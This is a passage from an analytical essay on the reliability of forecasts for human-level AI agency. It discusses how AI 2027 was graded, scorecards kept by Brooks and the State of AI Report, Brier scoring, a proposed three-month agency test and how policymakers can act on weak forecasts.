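Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarise as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and those seven would have made up nearly half the grade. This is reasonable, but it means the grade depends on how they sorted the predictions.

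The result also depends on which prediction they compare reality with. The time-horizon graph they published with the scenario contained an error. The 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model in which AI can do all the coding by March 2027.

The starting point also affected the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research, which was especially low. In a reply to a reviewer at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start. The low grade mostly reflects that revision, not slow improvement.

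Events have since caught up somewhat with the scenario. Todd cites the group's later estimate that they have moved at 70–90% of its pace. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion a year.

Stretching the story's timeline to match a grade gives new dates for its events. The most dramatic ones, from the automation of coding to superintelligence, take place during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the events somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future.

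All of this assumes that the later part of the story will be delayed by the same factor as the first part, which the grades can't establish. Someone who expected AI progress to stall in 2027 could have predicted the same numbers for 2025. The distinctive claim in *AI 2027* is that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year, and nothing so far has tested it directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether those events would begin in 2027.

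### What people predicted about agents

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to falsify. Agents caught on quickly in programming. The AI Futures Project quotes a statement from September 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. General-purpose agents that book trips or fill in spreadsheets had trouble finding users. Even for programmers, the benefit was unclear at first. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

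*AI 2027* was more specific about agents and mostly right. It predicted that by mid-2025 personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use, that specialised coding agents would begin to change programming, and that agents would be impressive but unreliable. But it was published only a few months before then, so these predictions needed much less foresight than those in its later chapters.

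In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but there is no good evidence that it was true of programmers in general. Even Anthropic's own report of passing 90% came more than a year after his first deadline. His forecast was clearly too early for the whole industry, but it was a better guide to where programming at AI companies was heading than many people thought at the time.

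Other confident predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" (2025) and rates it mostly false. It also lists the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and it didn't arrive in time. Musk runs an AI company, so Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic depends on which leaders and claims he counted.

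Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public scorecard on the sceptical side. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they "held up pretty well", though he was slightly too optimistic overall. These are the ones closest to the subject of agency:

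| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | What Brooks says now |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A widely available conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, settled early |
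| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks admits he had no idea in 2018 that the next big thing would be language models. He says the conversational agent failed because these models have no memory they can update, apart from the text they are currently working with. He thinks they would need something like a record of past episodes and probably continuous changes to the model itself. Memory matters for agency because a system that pursues a goal for months has to remember what it has done.

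In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions early, leaving 19 open, none dated before 2030. Most are of the form "no earlier than", which is easier to get right than a precise date. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2029 or 2129. His record is good evidence that he wasn't too pessimistic about robots, but it doesn't show that his dates were close.

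Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis is more debatable. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Most people would say that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, already offers one. He doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff can tell the cars what to do when they get stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In his view, companies have not delivered what they promised. However, when he scored his forecast for 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote operators, which made that forecast harder to get right.

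A similar dispute is likely over agents. If an AI runs a project for a year and people step in a dozen times to correct it, some experts will say that human-level agency has arrived and others will disagree. Forecasters who grade their own predictions can then choose the answer that favors them.

### Does skill at short-range forecasts carry over?

No forecast that human-level agency would arrive by a given date has ever come true under a demanding definition. We therefore have to judge forecasters by how well they predict other things, such as benchmark results or a company's revenue, which can usually be checked within a year or two. There is some direct evidence on whether this way of judging them works.

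In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a year of results is almost no evidence about which group has the better date for HLMI. One reason is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Lifland takes a high benchmark score as much stronger evidence that AGI is close than Erdil does.

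The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar connection in its tournament. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risks to humanity were all close to zero. The resolved questions covered bioweapons and energy as well as AI, and the long-term ones were about catastrophes, so this is only indirect evidence about timelines for agency.

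Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to outperform two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow changes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is a reason to take trends seriously over a few years, but a weaker reason to trust them when forecasting an event that would end the trend.

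There is very little evidence about longer-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, searched for old forecasts of ten years or more to check how accurate they had been. In *How feasible is long range forecasting?*, he reports that he could learn little from them because many were too vague to judge, the information needed to check them was often missing, and forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Minsky's "within a generation" is too vague to judge, and he didn't say how confident he was.

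The best exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts fell due in 2022. The researchers chose events that are uncommon but not extremely rare, with a base rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years.

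Specialists made better forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage. So short-range skill seems to carry over to longer ranges when the question stays the same. For AI, the closest equivalent would be someone who predicts next year's time horizons well and then predicts time horizons for 2035, rather than a date for human-level agency.

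Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. The results also depend on a few events that might have gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The specialists could also study why several countries had built nuclear weapons by 1988 while others had tried and given up. AI forecasters have no such examples of machines that reached human-level agency and others that narrowly failed. Armstrong and Sotala expected AI experts to predict badly for this reason, since people develop good judgement mainly on tasks where they soon find out whether they were right.

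Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that takes steady work and progress that needs a new idea. People can predict the first kind fairly well, much as managers can estimate how long somebody else's project will take. For the second kind, they pointed out that mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. The researchers who named 2054 were attempting that kind of forecast. Recent success with benchmarks is relevant to the date of human-level agency if getting there mostly requires more of the same work, but much less so if it requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

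Benchmark scores have recently risen faster than forecast, so anyone who gave a late date because they expected slow gains should move it earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its panel of experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Someone who gave a late date because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things has much less reason to change it.

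The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will barely distinguish between the two groups, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts gave it 91%.

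## What would a timeline need in order to be reliable?

Nobody can check whether forecasts of human-level agency are calibrated, because its arrival is a single event that hasn't happened yet. Readers have to judge a forecast by its method and by how well the same person or method predicts other things. Eight requirements follow from this.

A forecast must define the event and state what evidence will settle whether it has happened. Professional forecasters sometimes get this wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress after asking experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel would pick each of three scenarios at the end of 2030. An expert could answer 23% for "rapid" while seeing no chance that most of the panel would pick it. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal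 Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had no scenario to choose. The institute revised its report after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

A forecast should also give probabilities for several years. Adamczewski urges people who report the AI Impacts survey to give at least two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than only the year with a 50% chance. A panel should also show how much its members disagree, because a median on its own shows neither their disagreement nor each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

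If the forecast depends on conditions, such as nobody slowing AI down, the forecaster should state them and say how likely they are.

Other people should be able to rerun the method. Adamczewski published his code along with the survey data, so a reader who disagrees with his use of the median can switch to the mean and see how much the date changes. A model that anyone can rerun may still be wrong, but critics can find out which assumption produces the date. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce these models.

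The forecaster should predict some milestones that can be checked soon. LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Readers therefore learned within months that these experts had underestimated progress, at least in programming contests. The forecaster also has to say in advance how reaching or missing a milestone would change her final date. For example, she might say that she will move her median from 2033 to 2037 if no agent can complete month-long projects by the end of 2028.

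A forecaster who changes her mind should date the revision, explain it and leave the old forecast where people can find it. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years with his later one of about 2030, and sided with the first. Axios reports that Hassabis had become more confident in the industry's technical approach, but that explanation doesn't include which results persuaded him or how much each one moved his date.

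Forecasters and the people who supply their evidence should disclose their interests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day that OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Readers who know about a financial interest can check for mistakes that would favor it, though the interest alone doesn't make a forecast or a test result wrong.

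The last requirement is a scored record of earlier forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Then square the result, and average the squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

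A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (The Forecasting Research Institute now also uses a version that runs from 0% to 100%, on which constant coin-flip guesses get 50%, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains.)

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% instead, her expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse.

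Suppose forecaster A gives human-level agency a 50% chance within three years, 70% within five and 90% within ten. Forecaster B gives it 5%, 10% and 30%. If the event comes in year four, it has not happened within three years but has happened within five and within ten. A's squared errors are then 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.12. B's are 0.0025, 0.81 and 0.49, which average 0.43. The table includes three other outcomes:

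| When the event happens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Year two | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Year four | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Year eight | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Not within ten years | 0.52 | 0.03 |

If the event comes in year eight, B does better than A, even though A gave it a 90% chance of coming within ten years and B gave it only 30%. A loses because she also gave high probabilities that it would come within three and five years. If they had been asked only about ten years, A would have won easily, so the choice of years can decide who looks better.

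One of LEAP's questions has the same weakness. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's claimed proof, that forecast will score 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline. A probability for 2027 would have shown how surprised the experts were.

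A and B each gave three probabilities, but a single date settles all of them. Suppose the event comes in year four, and a reader had trusted A and B equally until then. A gave years four and five a combined 20% chance, while B gave them 5%. The outcome was four times as likely on A's forecast, so the reader should now think there is an 80% chance that A had the better forecast. This one outcome tells us little about A's calibration, because events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten, and an overconfident forecaster is sometimes right.

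We can only measure calibration with many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to events that each have a 50% chance of happening. With ten independent questions, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of the events happen and her overconfidence would not show. With 100, the chance that at least 70 happen is less than one in 20,000.

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent, because a year of surprisingly fast progress affects many of them at once. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* between their outcomes, they provide about as much evidence as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions are equivalent to only about five independent ones. A good forecasting record therefore needs questions from several years as well as several subjects.

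Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones that resolve within six to 24 months, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. There is some evidence that quick feedback helps. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a similar experiment from 2021 to 2023. By its second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

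Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions. Someone who gives 5% to each of 100 unlikely events, five of which happen, scores below 0.05 without having any idea which five will happen.

### A model test for human-level agency

*Samotsvety (2023)*, a forecasting group's update to its AGI timelines, makes a serious attempt to define AGI. Under its definition, AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that could pass a conversation test in which judges try to tell it apart from a human who is in the top 5% and can consult experts. This is a demanding test of knowledge and conversation, but it doesn't require the system to pursue a goal for longer than the conversation lasts. AGI also counts as having arrived once such a system exists, which could be long before anyone tests it.

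A definition can be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition for requiring robotics, which an AI might not need for remote work or scientific research, and for leaving out long-horizon agency and original scientific insight.

A question about agency could instead resolve "yes" for a given year if one AI system passes the following test by 31 December.

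- Tasks: The system gets 60 assignments, ten each in software, data analysis, legal research, online retail, event planning and journalism. An independent panel draws them from a secret collection. Each comes with a one-page brief that gives the aim but not the method, and halfway through, something important changes, such as the budget.
- Duration: Each assignment takes an experienced professional about 500 working hours, or three months. The system gets three months too.
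- Supervision: The client may answer questions for up to an hour a month, but may not suggest methods or correct mistakes. Professionals work under the same limit in a trial run.
- Cost: Computing at public prices, plus any human help, costs no more than a professional's pay for the same assignment.
- Success: Judges who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work accept at least 48 of the 60 results. This is 80%, the share of professionals' work that they accepted in the trial run. An assignment counts as a failure if the system cheats, breaks the law or exceeds its permissions.

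A forecaster would then give her probability for several years, such as 2028, 2030 and 2035, and her probability that no system will ever pass.

These rules have several loopholes. For example, a system could fail every event-planning assignment and still pass by getting 48 of the other 50 right. The panel could prevent this by requiring at least six successes in each field.

Companies could also pass by trying repeatedly. A system with a true success rate of only 70% on such assignments has about a 6% chance of completing 48 or more. If ten systems of this quality take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 44%. Requiring a second pass on new assignments reduces that chance to about 3%.

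An AI may work so fast that the test measures the wrong thing. If it finishes a three-month assignment in two days, it only has to remember two days of work, and it never has to keep pursuing a goal while the world changes. Some assignments should therefore last the full three months however fast the AI is. One example is running an online shop for a season, because the AI has to wait for customers and suppliers.

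The judges might recognise an AI's writing style and treat its work differently, so the panel should ask them to guess whether a person or an AI did each piece. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the comparison isn't blind.

The most likely problem is that nobody will run the test. Timing three professionals on each assignment would take 90,000 hours and cost $4.5 million at $50 an hour. If nobody pays, the question resolves "no" even if a capable system exists. Funders could commit the money in advance. Alternatively, the rules could let a panel decide from other evidence, but that would bring back the vague judgements the test was supposed to remove.

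The repaired test would still not satisfy everyone who asks about agency, because a client chooses every goal and all the work happens at a computer. A pass would show that a machine can pursue other people's goals for three months about as well as professionals do. Whether a machine can do this is a narrower question than the original, but we could answer it.

### "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report* is an annual review by Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later. The 2026 edition, published on 8 October, made nine. "AGI 2027" is the full text of one entry in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

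The prediction "AGI 2027" breaks the publication's own rules. State of AI Report (2026) promises that every prediction will have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and adds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". "AGI 2027" has no definition of AGI and no threshold, and even its deadline is unclear, because the next edition will probably appear in October 2027, months before the year ends.

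Two of the other predictions are more informative about agency. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, calls this a practical measure of continual learning, an ability that many sceptics think current systems lack. The other is that an autonomous team of AIs will set its own research agenda and, given equal time and computing power, beat human-led research on models. For both predictions, the grader would still have to decide which agent, which tasks and whose measurements count.

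The 2026 edition graded two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The two right predictions were that a major AI lab would return to open models to please the American government and that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard. The three wrong ones were about shopping by AI agents, a video game generated in real time and "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy.

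The five partial successes depend most on the grader:

- Agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but experts didn't broadly agree that they were significant.
- An attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The Security Council discussed AI risks in September, but no attack had been shown to trigger the debate.
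- A film made with substantial help from AI would win over audiences and cause a backlash. One short film won a public vote and then lost its cinema screenings after protests.
- Opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 American elections. It became a campaign issue, but the November results weren't in.
- President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would strike the order down. He issued an order against such laws, but there was no such ruling.

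A stricter grader would count most of these as wrong and leave the election prediction open. The score is 45% if each partial success earns half a point and 20% if only full successes count. That 20% is the lowest share of full successes in any year since the predictions began in 2018. Across all 69 graded predictions, the scores are 57% and 48%. The State of AI Report publishes a reason for each grade, so anyone can regrade the predictions, and it warns readers to be suspicious of the partial successes.

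The State of AI Report's forecasts have no probabilities, so even a perfect grader couldn't tell whether they are calibrated. If only two of ten came true, forecasters who had been certain of all ten would have a Brier score of 0.80, while forecasters who had given each a 20% chance would score 0.16 and be perfectly calibrated. The second interpretation could be right, since the report says it deliberately picks unlikely events.

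### Four forecasts compared

The table applies the eight requirements to "AGI 2027" and three forecasts from earlier sections.

| Requirement | LEAP's AGI forecast | AI Futures model | Hassabis: "two to three years" | "AGI 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Yes, but the panel's opinion settles it | Yes, but hard for outsiders to observe | A broad definition and a possible test | No |
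| Probabilities for several years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stated conditions | Median date assumes AGI before 2100 | Assumes nobody slows AI down | No | No |
| Method others can rerun | Others can ask new people the same questions | Yes, with their own settings | No | No |
| Early milestones | Yes | Yes | Names missing abilities, without dates | Other predictions, with no stated link |
| Dated revisions | Yes, in successive waves | Yes, with reasons | Dated interviews, with general reasons | Too new to have any |
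| Disclosed interests | Run by a research institute, though some panellists work in AI | Run by a nonprofit known for *AI 2027* | Well known, as Google's AI chief | Yes, an investor in AI |
| Scored record | Few questions have resolved | Grades its own scenario | No | Grades its own predictions |

One possible test is what Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, Kanchwala reports. A company would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The result would be hard to dispute if no later knowledge had leaked into the training data. But the test would measure scientific creativity, so a system could pass without being able to run a project for months.

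"AGI 2027" is the hardest of the four forecasts to check because it doesn't define AGI. It comes from the publication with the longest public track record of the four, but a good record on other questions can't make up for the missing definition.

LEAP and the AI Futures model do much better, but their dates are still far apart. LEAP's median expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, whereas in January 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had medians of 2035 and 2030 for a similar milestone. Forecasts that meet the requirements can still be wrong, but people can find out sooner which ones are. For example, LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project both make predictions about time horizons, so we can compare those predictions first.

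### Should planners use dates at all?

Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of specific years as "low" in robustness. They give a "high" rating to trends in computing power and investment, and to the general movement of timelines towards earlier dates. This last rating seems generous, because they note elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them all wrong in the same direction.

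The report recommends that institutions outside the AI companies test influential forecasting models as thoroughly as other scientists test climate models, by rebuilding them, challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. It also recommends continuous evaluation of AI, with new questions every month and secret test sets, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. RAND has an interest in this recommendation, since the report names it among the organisations that do this sort of evaluation and says that funders should expand the work. The report also discloses that language models wrote most of its first draft, which researchers directed, checked and revised.

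They also propose agreeing in advance on events that would make governments reassess their plans. Their two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both need better definitions. The first doesn't specify a success rate, so one lucky project might count. The second depends on what "substantially automated" means. Benaich cites Anthropic's own index, on which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But people still set the tasks and supervised the work, so officials could disagree about whether this was a quarter of the way to full automation or no automation at all.

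Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a particular policy. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. The best response to a milestone also depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. A promise to hold a review within a month is easier to keep than a promise to stop all large training runs.

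They argue more broadly that planners should ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could do the same for human-level agents by picking scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, then working out what they would need in each. This approach works even if experts never agree on whether the median is 2030 or 2050.

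The weakness of this approach is that there are always more plausible scenarios than a government can afford to prepare for. To choose among them, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the danger of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Dates matter too, because some preparations are slow. If a new unemployment system takes four years to build, whether to start it this year depends on how likely people are to need it in about five years. Planners who use scenarios still need a forecast, though it can be less precise.

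### What to do with a weak forecast

A decision-maker can start by working out how much precision she needs. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if human-level agents arrive within five years, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance that they arrive by then is above 5%. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 10%, so she should buy it whichever of them she believes. If the precaution costs $8 billion, the threshold is 40%. A better forecast is worth paying for only in this second case, because the choice then depends on which forecaster is right.

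She can treat a forecast without probabilities as a scenario. She can't tell from Hassabis's "two to three years" how likely human-level AI is by the end of 2029, but she can ask what her department would regret not having started if he is right. She can also add the milestones he left out. Tom's Guide reports that in April he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems. If his range is right, there should be clear progress on all three during 2027, and she can decide now what would count as progress. If little has changed by the end of that year, she should give the scenario less weight.

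The forecast "AGI 2027" is less useful because it shows only that an investor in AI is optimistic about AI, which a reader would already expect. The reader would learn more from watching whether agents halve their failure rate after a month on the job.

When a forecaster has an interest in the outcome, readers can give more weight to statements that go against that interest. If the head of an AI company moves his predicted date later, he gives up some of the excitement that attracts investors, so his revision is probably better evidence than an equally large move to an earlier date.

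She can also choose policies that don't depend much on the date. Sarma and colleagues recommend hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, which would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They suggest that security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before companies release it. They also suggest that help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, as long as the system for delivering that help already exists.

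If an expensive policy only makes sense if human-level agents arrive early, a policymaker can fund it in stages. A ministry that plans for such agents by 2029 could fund the first year now and release the rest only if machines have reached the milestones it wrote down for 2027.
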